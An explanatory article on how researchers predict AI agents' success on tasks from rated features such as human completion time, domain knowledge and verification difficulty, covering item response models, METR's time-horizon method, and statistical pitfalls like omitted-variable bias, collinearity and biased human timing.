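# Predicting AI Task Success from Annotated Task Features

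## What does it mean to predict AI success from features of a task?

To predict AI success from task features, researchers start with a collection of tasks, such as software bugs to fix or questions to answer. People or language models rate each task on properties that might make it hard. AI systems attempt the tasks, and the researchers look for a formula that predicts the chance of success from the ratings. Here, a task feature is a property that someone rates or measures without looking at whether the AI succeeded. The success rate is the share of an AI system's attempts at a task that meet the task's success criterion.

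Such a formula would be useful because AI performance is uneven in ways that are hard to guess. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tested six leading models on picture puzzles that people can solve by looking carefully, such as following a rope through its crossings. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Coding agents that could write their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. People usually call this uneven performance "jagged", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does.

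The time a task takes people does not fully determine whether an AI will succeed at it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports how GPT-5 (a 2025 model) did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since the tasks are similar in length, something else about them must also matter.

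Many features of a task might predict whether an AI agent succeeds at it. The agent may be able to check its answer before submitting it, a property known as checkability. The task may resemble material from the model's training, demand specialist knowledge, or be messy in the way that real work is messier than an exam question. These features are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that long tasks are probably rarer in training than short ones, and that they may also call for more specialist knowledge and offer more steps at which to fail. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), training by trial and error has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. So the tasks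 that are easiest to check may also be the ones that models have practised most.

### The table behind the studies

The data for such a study form a table, with a row for each task and a column for each feature. The invented example below shows ten attempts by one agent at each of six tasks. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Three of the columns use 1-to-5 scales from *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026), a study that predicted which coding tasks AI agents would solve. A higher number means that the task requires more specialist knowledge, has an answer that is harder to verify, or is of a more unusual kind, depending on the scale. The last column comes from a formula explained below.

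| Task | Human completion time | Domain knowledge | Verification difficulty | Atypicality | Success rate | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable throughout a file | 2 min | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 99% |
| Reword an error message that users keep misreading | 16 min | 2 | 5 | 4 | 30% | 62% |
| Convert customer records to a new file format | 32 min | 2 | 1 | 2 | 90% | 92% |
| Fix a calendar bug that moves meetings by an hour | 64 min | 3 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 69% |
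| Speed up a simulation to a stated target | 512 min | 4 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 57% |
| Find the cause of a server crash that happens once a week | 1,024 min | 5 | 5 | 4 | 10% | 6% |

The agent does better on the simulation, which takes a person more than eight hours, than on the 16-minute error message. But the ratings on every scale are lowest for the quickest task and highest, or tied for highest, for the slowest. Nobody could tell from the server crash alone whether the agent fails because the job is long, because it needs deep knowledge, or because a fix is hard to confirm.

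### From a description to a probability

In the calendar bug example, a program moves a weekly meeting by an hour whenever the clocks change. The agent receives the bug report and the program's code and has to submit a fix. Automatic tests then check whether the fix works.

A feature rating is the value that a person or a language model gives a task on one feature, following written instructions called a rubric. For most of their features, Ge and colleagues gave the language model Claude Opus 4.6 the problem statement, the tests and a reference solution, and asked it to rate the task on each scale. On their domain-knowledge scale, 1 means anyone with basic Python could make the fix, 3 means the fix requires knowledge of a particular programming framework, and 5 means it requires obscure or highly specialised knowledge. The calendar bug gets a 3 for domain knowledge, a 3 for verification difficulty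 because there are some edge cases to consider, and a 2 for atypicality because such bugs are common in calendar software.

Human completion time is how long a person with relevant skills takes to finish the task. Researchers either time this directly or estimate it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used tasks that ran from one second to 30 hours in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. These include a three-second question about which file is a shell script and an eight-hour task to speed up trading software. Researchers usually enter time as a logarithm, which amounts to counting doublings. One minute doubled six times is 64 minutes, so the calendar bug scores 6.

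Next comes a regression, a procedure for finding the formula that best turns the feature columns into the outcome. In the simplest kind the formula multiplies each feature by a number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Suppose that a regression on a much larger table of tasks gave this:

difficulty = −4 + 0.4 × doublings + 0.3 × domain knowledge + 0.5 × verification difficulty + 0.2 × atypicality

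For the calendar bug that is −4 + 2.4 + 0.9 + 1.5 + 0.4, or 1.2.

The coefficient of 0.5 on verification difficulty means that if two tasks have the same completion time, domain knowledge and atypicality, but their verification ratings differ by one point, the formula puts their difficulties 0.5 apart. This is what "holding other features fixed" means. The regression estimates this difference from whatever tasks are in the table, without anyone controlling the other features, so if hard-to-verify tasks are nearly always long as well, there are few informative comparisons to use. A feature's independent weight is the predictive contribution it keeps when the other measured features are in the formula.

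A difficulty of 1.2 is not yet a probability. Difficulties can run as high or as low as one likes, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The logistic curve, written σ, does the conversion:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The curve has the shape of a stretched S. It is close to 0 when z is very negative, passes through 0.5 when z is 0, and flattens out near 1. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for human intelligence and attainment tests, uses this curve to set a test-taker's ability against an item's difficulty:

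P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty)

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. If the agent in the table has an ability of 2.0, its ability exceeds the difficulty of the calendar bug by 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. Its chance of success is then σ(0.8) = 0.69, the 69% in the last column.

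Because the curve bends, a coefficient on the difficulty scale does not translate into a fixed number of percentage points. Raising the calendar bug's verification difficulty from 3 to 4 lowers its predicted chance of success from 69% to 57%, but the same increase for the variable-renaming task lowers it only from 99% to 98%.

The abilities and difficulties come from a record of which agents solved which tasks. A computer searches for the numbers that best fit the whole record, so a task that only the strongest agents solve gets a high difficulty. The prediction depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so researchers have to choose where zero lies. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, centred the abilities at zero.

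A difficulty estimated in this way is called an item difficulty. It cannot serve as a task feature because it is calculated from the outcomes, so the features have to predict it. Ge and colleagues first fitted the Rasch model to past results, then held the difficulties fixed and used ridge regression to predict them from the task features. (Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, which makes the formula less likely to fit noise in the data.) The regression can then predict a new task's difficulty from its features alone, and the Rasch formula converts that difficulty into a probability of success for any agent of known ability. METR's time-horizon model uses the same curve with human completion time in place of the estimated difficulty.

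Item difficulty depends on more than how hard a task is in the ordinary sense. Krsteski and Meyer note that it can also reflect over-strict grading, an environment that makes the task impossible, or models having seen the problem before. All of these affect whether models succeed.

### How good is a prediction?

A residual is the observed value minus the value the formula predicted. The formula predicted a 69% success rate for the calendar bug, and the observed rate was 50%, so the residual is −19 percentage points. The simulation task has a residual of +13 percentage points. When human completion time is the only feature in the formula, the residual in the success rate is called excess success.

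R² summarizes the residuals as a single number, the share of the variation in the outcome that the formula explains. If we predict the average success rate, 58%, for all six tasks, the squared errors add up to 0.61. The squared errors of the formula's predictions add up to 0.16, so R² is 1 − 0.16/0.61, or about 0.74. R² is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than predicting the average every time.

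R² depends heavily on whether the outcome is a single attempt or a success rate averaged over many attempts, because averages are less noisy. If an agent truly has a 50% chance at a task, no formula can predict which attempts will succeed, but it may predict the average almost exactly. An R² of 0.8 for averages and an R² of 0.3 for single attempts can therefore describe equally good models. R² can also mislead when a formula is tested on the tasks used to fit it, since adding a feature to an ordinary regression never worsens its fit to those tasks, even if the feature is useless. Careful researchers fit the formula on some tasks and score its predictions on others.

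AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the formula gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table contains 35 successes and 25 failures, which make 875 pairs. If each pair from the same task counts as half a point, the formula's AUC is 0.80. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every prediction would leave it at 0.80 even though the probabilities would then be badly wrong.

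AUC can also make a formula look better than it is when the data cover several agents. Suppose one agent solves 80% of a set of tasks and another solves 20%, and a predictor gives each agent its own average on every task. The predictor uses no information about how the tasks differ, but its AUC is again 0.80, because most successes come from the strong agent and most failures from the weak one. Krsteski and Meyer make this argument in general form and recommend also checking whether the predicted difficulties put the tasks in the right order. An AUC is therefore informative mainly when compared with that of a baseline that uses information about the agents but not the tasks, like the one Ge and colleagues used for new tasks, which predicts each agent's average success rate.

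### Forecasting, explaining and finding causes

Researchers build these models for different purposes, and a single paper can slide from one to another without saying so.

Forecasting is the most modest aim. Someone writing a new benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) would like to know how hard a draft task is before paying to run agents on it. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, at $350 to $500. A forecast can use any feature, even the length of the task description, if it improves predictions on held-out tasks, regardless of why it works. But the feature must be available when the forecast is made. Ge and colleagues gave their rater the reference solution, which a benchmark designer would have but a manager with an unsolved problem would not.

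To explain failures, the features also have to mean something to a reader. Ge and colleagues also tried embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. An embedding can help predict failure, but a reader can't learn from it what was hard about the task. Ratings on named scales are more informative, and so are residuals, the differences between observed and predicted difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer looked at a task from Django, a framework for building websites, whose difficulty they had predicted at 0.05 on a standardised scale. Its observed difficulty was 1.46, giving a residual of +1.41, where the positive sign means that the task was harder than expected. An audit by OpenAI had flagged the task because its description left out necessary information. This suggests a defect in the task more than a missing skill in the agents. However, Krsteski and Meyer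 worked through only two such cases, which illustrate the method but don't validate it.

Looking for causes means asking what would happen if someone changed the task. Suppose the agent fixing the calendar bug also received a test that reproduces the clock change, lowering the verification difficulty from 3 to 1. The formula's predicted chance of success would rise from 69% to 86%. But the formula was fitted to tasks that were already easy or hard to verify, and those may differ in other ways that nobody rated. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, since they cannot tell whether a task's tests and reference solution create difficulty or reveal difficulty that was already in the problem statement. They suggest building versions of a task that change one aspect of these materials at a time.

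## How can the effect of one feature be separated from the others?

A feature can predict success without having any influence on it, if it tends to occur together with a feature that does. Suppose that an agent succeeds at 70% of tasks that resemble its training material and at 50% of tasks that don't, and that being able to check an answer makes no difference at all. Suppose also that 80% of checkable tasks are familiar in this sense, but only 30% of uncheckable ones. With 100 tasks of each kind, the results look like this:

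| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 56 of 80 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Uncheckable | 21 of 30 (70%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

The agent succeeds at 70% of familiar tasks and 50% of unfamiliar ones, whether or not they are checkable. Checkable tasks still have a success rate 10 points higher overall (last column), because 80% of them are familiar, compared with 30% of uncheckable tasks. This gap equals the effect of familiarity (20 points) times the difference in the share of familiar tasks (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5). Someone who recorded only checkability would wrongly attribute the gap to it, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

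Leaving out a feature can also hide a real effect. Suppose that checkability does add 10 points, but that now 30% of checkable tasks and 80% of uncheckable tasks are familiar. If the agent succeeds at 80% of familiar checkable tasks and 60% of unfamiliar ones, its average on checkable tasks is 66%. Its success rates on uncheckable tasks are 10 points lower, at 70% and 50%, but more of those tasks are familiar, so the average is also 66% and the raw gap is zero. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, a review of common errors in medical research, describes this as a suppressor effect.

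Splitting the tasks into groups works well for two yes-or-no features, but five features with five levels each would make 3,125 groups, and most studies have a few hundred tasks or fewer. Researchers therefore use statistical models to make the comparison. The studies of AI tasks use four main designs.

### Residual analysis

Residual analysis starts by predicting success from human completion time alone. Kwa and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each agent:

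P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here, t is the task's human completion time, h is the agent's time horizon (the completion time at which its predicted success rate is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a time horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 per doubling, a four-hour task is two doublings beyond the horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(−1.2), or 23%. If the agent succeeds in four out of eight attempts, its excess success on that task is 27 percentage points.

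The researchers do this for every task, average over agents if there are several, and then fit a line relating excess success to the feature. A downward slope means that agents do worse on tasks with more of the feature than the tasks' lengths predict. Kwa and colleagues used this design for their messiness score, which counts the ways a task resembles untidy real work. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, used it for around 25 features, one at a time. That analysis flipped the sign, so a positive residual means a task is harder than its length predicts.

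The method is simple and easy to plot, but it is designed to control only for length. If messy tasks also tend to be unfamiliar, familiarity can produce a slope for messiness, just as it produced the gap for checkability above.

### Joint regression

A joint regression puts all the features into one formula, as in the calendar-bug example. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem shows what "holding the others fixed" means here. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents it as a way to get a feature's coefficient in two steps. The first is to predict the feature from all the other features and keep the leftover, the part they don't account for. The second is to relate success to that leftover.

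In the opening example, 80 of the 110 familiar tasks are checkable, or 73%. Familiarity therefore predicts a checkability of 0.73 for every familiar task, which is 0.27 too low for the checkable ones and 0.73 too high for the rest. The agent does equally well on checkable and uncheckable familiar tasks, and the same is true among unfamiliar tasks. These differences between actual and predicted checkability are therefore unrelated to success, so the coefficient on checkability is correctly zero.

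The phrase "holding fixed" can wrongly suggest that the other features were actually kept constant. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), another textbook, points out that the theorem is pure algebra, which cannot hold anything constant in the world. The regression also adjusts only for features in the table, and only as accurately as someone has rated them. Adding a feature that is a consequence of the one under study can even make the estimated effect less accurate.

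### Why residual analysis understates a feature's effect

The theorem also shows a flaw in residual analysis, which removes length from the outcome but not from the feature. Recovering the joint coefficient requires removing length from the feature, while removing it from the outcome is optional.

The size of the error is easy to derive if all the relationships are straight lines. Put length and the feature on standardised scales, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Suppose that the truth is

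success = b × length + c × feature + noise

leaving out the constant. The feature divides into a part that length predicts and a remainder that is unrelated to length:

feature = r × length + remainder

The remainder has a variance of 1 − r². Substituting this into the equation for success gives

success = (b + cr) × length + c × remainder + noise

The first step of residual analysis predicts success from length alone, so its slope is b + cr. The cr term is the part of the feature's effect that varies with length, and this step counts it as an effect of length. The residual is c × remainder + noise.

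The second step relates this to the whole feature. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor. The covariance is c(1 − r²), because only the remainder contributes to it, and the feature's variance is 1. So the estimated slope is

c(1 − r²)

Suppose that raising the feature by one standard deviation actually lowers the success rate by 10 points, so c = −0.10, and that the feature correlates with length at r = 0.6. Residual analysis relates the leftover success to the whole feature and gives −0.10 × (1 − 0.6²) = −0.064, which understates the effect by more than a third. Relating the leftover success to only the part of the feature that length doesn't predict corrects this. The covariance is then divided by a variance of 1 − r² instead of 1, which gives back c.

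This calculation assumes a linear model, so the exact factor does not apply to METR's data, where the first step fits an S-shaped curve for each agent and success rates must stay between 0% and 100%. If the curve predicts a 3% success rate for a task, the agent can fall short by at most 3 points, however messy the task is. The linear case is still a reasonable guide to the direction of the error. The estimate shrinks towards zero without changing sign, so researchers who ignore the link between length and the feature should miss real effects more often than they find false ones. This matters for the messiness result because Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks also tend to take people longer.

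Researchers in other fields have long known about the problem. Freckleton (2002), in *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology*, criticised biologists for regressing residuals instead of using multiple regression. *Multivariable Mendelian Randomization*, a paper on genetic methods, calls the same two steps an "ad hoc approach which has no clear theoretical basis" and adds that they ignore the uncertainty in the estimates they start from.

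### Two-stage item-response models

The designs above predict success rates directly. The alternative is to estimate each task's item difficulty first and then ask which features predict it.

This idea comes from educational testing. In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model, which keeps the Rasch formula but calculates each item's difficulty by adding up contributions from its features. *Logistic Knowledge Tracing* (2020), a paper on modelling how students learn, credits the model with introducing the idea that several distinct "cognitive operations" may combine to make an item difficult. Suppose each column of digits in a subtraction test adds 0.3 to the difficulty and each borrowing adds 0.8. Then 52 − 17, with two columns and one borrowing, has a difficulty of 2 × 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.4. A tester can calculate this difficulty for a new item before any student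 has seen it.

In Fischer's model the features determine the difficulty completely, so two items with the same features must be equally hard. That is rarely true. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) gives a version with an extra term for whatever the features miss:

difficulty of an item = sum of (amount of each feature × that feature's contribution) + leftover

The same paper mentions a reading test for American teachers on which four kinds of features (syntax, meaning, cognitive demand and knowledge demand) accounted for about 65% of the variance in item difficulty. In 2004 De Boeck and Wilson published a general framework for such models, which *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) calls explanatory item response theory.

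Ge and colleagues' study of coding tasks follows this tradition but fixes the difficulties before adding the features. The researchers also tried estimating everything at once, as Fischer's model does, but preferred the two-stage version because it seemed to predict slightly better. But with their ratings and embeddings combined, the all-at-once version had the higher AUC on two of the four benchmarks and the lower on two, and the gap was never more than about 0.015.

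This method also has two stages, but it avoids the flaw in residual analysis. The first stage of residual analysis assigns to length any predictive power it shares with the feature, before the feature is considered. Here the first stage uses only the pattern of successes and failures, and the second stage considers all the features together.

The design has its own weaknesses. It assigns each task one difficulty for all agents, so the second stage can't show that one agent struggles with obscure knowledge while another struggles with ambiguous instructions. The difficulty estimates also vary in reliability. If no agent solves a task, the results show that it is hard but not how hard, so its estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. An ordinary second-stage regression treats that estimate as just as reliable as one for a task that half the agents solved.

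### Tree ensembles, ablation and SHAP values

Every formula so far adds up the contributions of the features. But a feature may matter only in combination with another, or only beyond some threshold. For instance, an answer that is hard to check might lower the chance of success slightly in a two-minute task and a great deal in a two-day one.

A decision tree can represent such patterns. It sorts tasks by a series of questions, such as whether the correct fix changes more than three places in the code and whether the project has more than 1,000 files. The prediction for a task is the average outcome of the tasks with the same answers. A single tree's predictions are unstable, so researchers combine hundreds of trees. A random forest averages the predictions of trees built on different random samples of the data. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

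Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, used both kinds of tree ensemble on 45,769 coding tasks with 54 features. In predicting whether an agent would solve a task at least once, both ensembles reached an AUC of 0.863 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.750 for a logistic regression on the same features. The ensembles evidently captured patterns that a weighted sum of the features misses.

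The drawback is that hundreds of trees have no coefficients to read. One way to learn which features they rely on is ablation, or refitting the predictor without a feature or group of features and measuring the loss in accuracy. Al-Haque and Johnson divided their features into three groups, which described the correct code change, the repository (the project's files) and the wording of the prompt. Leaving out the code-change features lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.839, and leaving out the repository features lowered it to 0.850.

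Features can be informative even when removing them causes losses as small as those. The code-change features reached 0.846 on their own and the repository features 0.839. Much of the useful information is present in both groups, so when one is missing, the trees can use the other. An ablation therefore measures what a feature adds to the features that remain. If two features are near-duplicates, removing either one barely reduces performance, even when removing both would reduce it severely.

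SHAP values, the other common tool, split the difference between a single prediction and the average prediction into a contribution from each feature. To calculate them, one starts from the average prediction and reveals the task's features one at a time, noting how much the prediction changes at each step. The change depends on the order in which features are revealed, so a feature's SHAP value is the average change over all possible orders. Al-Haque and Johnson ranked features by their average absolute SHAP value.

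### What happens when features overlap

Joint regression avoids the bias in residual analysis. But if two features nearly always rise and fall together, the estimates of their separate effects depend on the quirks of the few tasks where they don't.

The variance inflation factor measures this price. To calculate it for a feature, one predicts that feature from all the others and takes the R² of the prediction:

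variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

The factor gives the increase in the variance of the feature's coefficient compared with a feature that is unrelated to the rest. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, grows by the square root of the factor. When there are only two features, R² is simply r², so the quantity 1 − r² from the derivation above turns up again:

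| Correlation between length and the feature | Share of the effect that residual analysis recovers | Variance inflation factor in joint regression | Standard error grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 | 2.3 |

At moderate correlations, joint regression is clearly better, since it removes a sizeable bias for a small loss of precision. At a correlation of 0.9, both methods do poorly. Joint regression gives a wide interval, so readers can at least see that the estimate is uncertain. Residual analysis gives a small estimate with a standard error that hardly grows, so a real effect can look like one precisely measured to be near zero.

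Suppose a study has 100 tasks, success rates scatter around the formula's predictions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and a feature's true effect is −10 points per standard deviation. If the feature is unrelated to length, the standard error of its estimated effect is about 3 points, and a typical 95% interval runs from −16 to −4. If the feature correlates with length at 0.9, the standard error is about 7 points and the interval runs from −23 to +3, so the study can no longer rule out that the feature has no effect or even helps. It would need more than 500 tasks to regain the original precision. Collinear predictors (predictors that largely duplicate each other) can produce unstable estimates and even coefficients with the wrong sign, as *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* warns about similar methods in research on ageing brains.

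Al-Haque and Johnson reduced overlap by repeatedly dropping the feature with the highest variance inflation factor until every factor was below 10. This removed nine of their 63 features, including the total number of lines changed, which largely repeats the counts of lines added and deleted. The highest remaining factor was 7.59, which would make a regression coefficient's standard error about 2.8 times larger than if the feature were uncorrelated with the others. That is tolerable with tens of thousands of tasks but would be a serious problem with 100. The filter also can't identify which of the overlapping features influences success, and it could remove the important one because it drops whichever feature is most predictable from the others.

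### Many features and few tasks

Studies of METR's tasks have on the order of 100 tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated messiness on 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and seven from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. Such datasets can look larger than they are because each task is attempted many times. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), METR's first public release of this data contains 41,629 runs but only 170 tasks. More runs give a better estimate of the success rate on each task, but they don't add variation in task features, which differ only between tasks. The second release has 228 tasks, 155 of them also in the first, so the paper does not count the two releases as independent replications.

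Even the number of tasks overstates the evidence, because tasks come in families, such as several versions of the same hacking challenge. Tasks in a family tend to share both their features and the unmeasured traits that make them easy or hard for AI. Suppose 100 tasks form 25 families of four, a feature has the same value throughout each family, and the residuals of any two tasks in a family correlate at 0.5. The 100 tasks then provide only as much information about that feature's effect as 40 unrelated tasks would.

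When Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons, they gave each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a family of one, instead of nine times. They calculated error bars with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. They resampled whole families first, then tasks within them, then runs. If a result depends on one unusual family, it will vary widely between resamples, which widens the error bars.

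Testing many features on the same small set of tasks also makes false positives likely. By the usual standard, a feature with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing significant. If 25 such features are tested, an average of 1.25 will appear significant, and if the tests are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. A researcher who tests 25 features and reports only the strongest result is therefore likely to report a significant effect even if none of the features matters.

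The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 25 features, each must pass at the 0.2% level, so its estimate has to be at least about 3.1 standard errors from zero instead of 2. The correction is stricter than necessary when the features overlap, as *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes about its own use of it. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Ge and colleagues used to compare their predictors with the baseline, is somewhat less strict. It applies the full correction only to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others.

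These corrections all make real effects harder to detect. In the invented study above, with 100 tasks and a true effect of −10 points, the chance of detecting the effect is about 92% if the feature is unrelated to length and is the only one tested. The chance drops to about 31% if the feature correlates with length at 0.9, and to about 5% if the researchers also apply a Bonferroni correction for 25 features. A null result from such a study is very weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

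### Why ridge regression and SHAP don't settle which feature matters

Ridge regression gives stable coefficients even when features overlap heavily, but it can't be relied on to separate their effects. It adds a penalty for the sum of the squared coefficients. Suppose that two features are exact copies of each other and together lower success by 10 points. The coefficients −10 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as −5 and −5. But the penalty is 100 for the first pair and 50 for the second, so ridge regression always gives the even split, regardless of how much each feature actually affects success.

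Something similar happens when the features are not quite identical. Suppose two standardised features correlate at 0.9, and only the first has an effect, of −10 points. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared coefficients, added to the average squared error, then even with unlimited data ridge regression gives about −4.8 for the first feature and −3.1 for the second. The second feature gets almost two-thirds as much weight as the first, despite having no effect. Predictions hardly suffer, since the two features nearly always move together. But a ranking of features by ridge coefficient, which Ge and colleagues used to choose 15 features for each of their ablations, partly reflects how the features correlate with one another.

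SHAP values can share credit in a similar way. In the opening example, suppose a perfect predictor gives 70% for every familiar task and 50% for every unfamiliar one, so its average prediction is 61%. For a task that is both checkable and familiar, if checkability comes first, the expected prediction rises from 61% to 66%, because most checkable tasks are familiar, and familiarity then adds the other 4 points. If familiarity comes first, it adds all 9 points and checkability adds none. Averaging the two orders gives checkability a SHAP value of 2.5 points, although the predictor never uses it.

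This result depends on how one fills in the features that are still hidden. The calculation above fills them in from tasks that share the revealed features. Another version fills them in from all tasks, which gives checkability exactly zero here. But that version describes only which features the fitted trees use. When two features are almost interchangeable, the trees may split on either one, and a slightly different sample of tasks could reverse their ranking.

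*Multiple regression and inference in ecology and conservation biology* (Mac Nally, 2002) distinguishes between finding the best predictive model and isolating how much of the variance each predictor explains. Ridge regression and tree ensembles are good tools for prediction, where it matters little how an effect is divided between two overlapping features. For isolating each feature's contribution, collecting different tasks is often most useful. In the opening example, adding 60 tasks that are checkable but unfamiliar and 40 that are familiar but uncheckable would reduce the correlation between the two features to zero.

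## How much does human completion time explain?

Most researchers start with human completion time and ask what other features add to it. On METR's software tasks, time predicts success well on its own. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the models they tested and fitted a straight line to these averages against the logarithm of human completion time. The fit had an R² of about 0.8.

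That figure depends heavily on the range of task lengths, which run from one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings. R² reflects how widely the tasks vary in length as well as how closely success follows length. If the scatter around the line stayed the same but the tasks covered only half as many doublings, for example from 4 minutes to 17 hours, an R² of 0.83 would fall to 0.55. With a third as many doublings, it would fall to 0.35. Every model from GPT-3.5 onwards solved at least 95% of the tasks in SWAA, METR's suite of one-step tasks that take people under a minute. Part of the R² therefore comes from the contrast between these tasks and the longer ones, which is easy to predict without a formula, since an AI is likely to find a three-second task easier than an eight-hour one.

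### METR's model

METR models a single AI system with the curve from the previous section, P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where h is the system's time horizon, t is the task's human completion time and β is the slope. With base-2 logarithms, the average slope on METR's tasks is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or 1.8. A system that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should succeed 35% of the time on two-hour tasks and 12% of the time on ten-hour tasks. The same slope implies that the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time, is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

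Because the model measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take to complete it, one system's time horizon doesn't depend on how other systems did. But two tasks that take humans the same time always get the same prediction, even if they differ in other ways.

METR gives each system its own slope, which lets task length matter more for some systems than for others. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR tested whether this improves predictions by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the model to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. A version with one slope for all systems predicted best. Either length matters about equally for weak and strong systems on these tasks, or there are too few tasks to show the difference.

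The shape of the curve is a bigger worry. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so when a system fails a few of them, the fitting procedure makes the whole curve shallower. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon it had measured at the time. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded in every attempt at a task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had only improved. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

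These choices also affect any study of excess success. A curve that is too shallow predicts too much success on the longest tasks, so systems appear to underperform on them. A feature that is common among long tasks can then look harmful because the curve is wrong.

### How METR timed people

METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of experience, to attempt the tasks. They worked in the same environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

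For most tasks, the human completion time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. This averages the logarithms of the times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours instead of two and a half. There are two exceptions:

- METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human times.
- The RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours, because people had a fixed eight hours to score as well as they could. An AI passes if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours.

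METR staff did the SWAA tasks in an app that could time answers of a second or two. The times for longer tasks include some overhead. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

A more serious problem is that METR counts only successful attempts. Suppose four people would need 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours to finish a task, but the two slower ones give up after three hours. The task's recorded length is then 1.4 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is half the 2.8 hours it would have been if all four had finished. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and on many of the longest tasks, most attempts failed.

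Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for discarding failed human attempts. They would have needed many more attempts to estimate how people's chance of success grows with time. Many failures also seemed irrelevant to AI, since some people lacked the right expertise and the payment scheme encouraged others to guess quickly or give up and move on. The researchers calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the people themselves, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR acknowledged that treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours would increase the measured task lengths.

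This bias is largest on tasks that people often fail, so it distorts comparisons between tasks. If it shortened every task by the same factor, it would only lower every time horizon by that factor. Suppose people often submit wrong answers to tasks that give them no way to check the answer. The recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short, and the formula would predict more AI success on them than actually occurs. The shortfall would look like an effect of checkability on AI, even if it came from leaving out the human failures.

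The times are also noisy. METR estimates in its March note that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably overestimates on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. METR's best guess was that correcting for noise would lower the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. According to the January note, the lengths of most of the longer tasks were estimated rather than timed.

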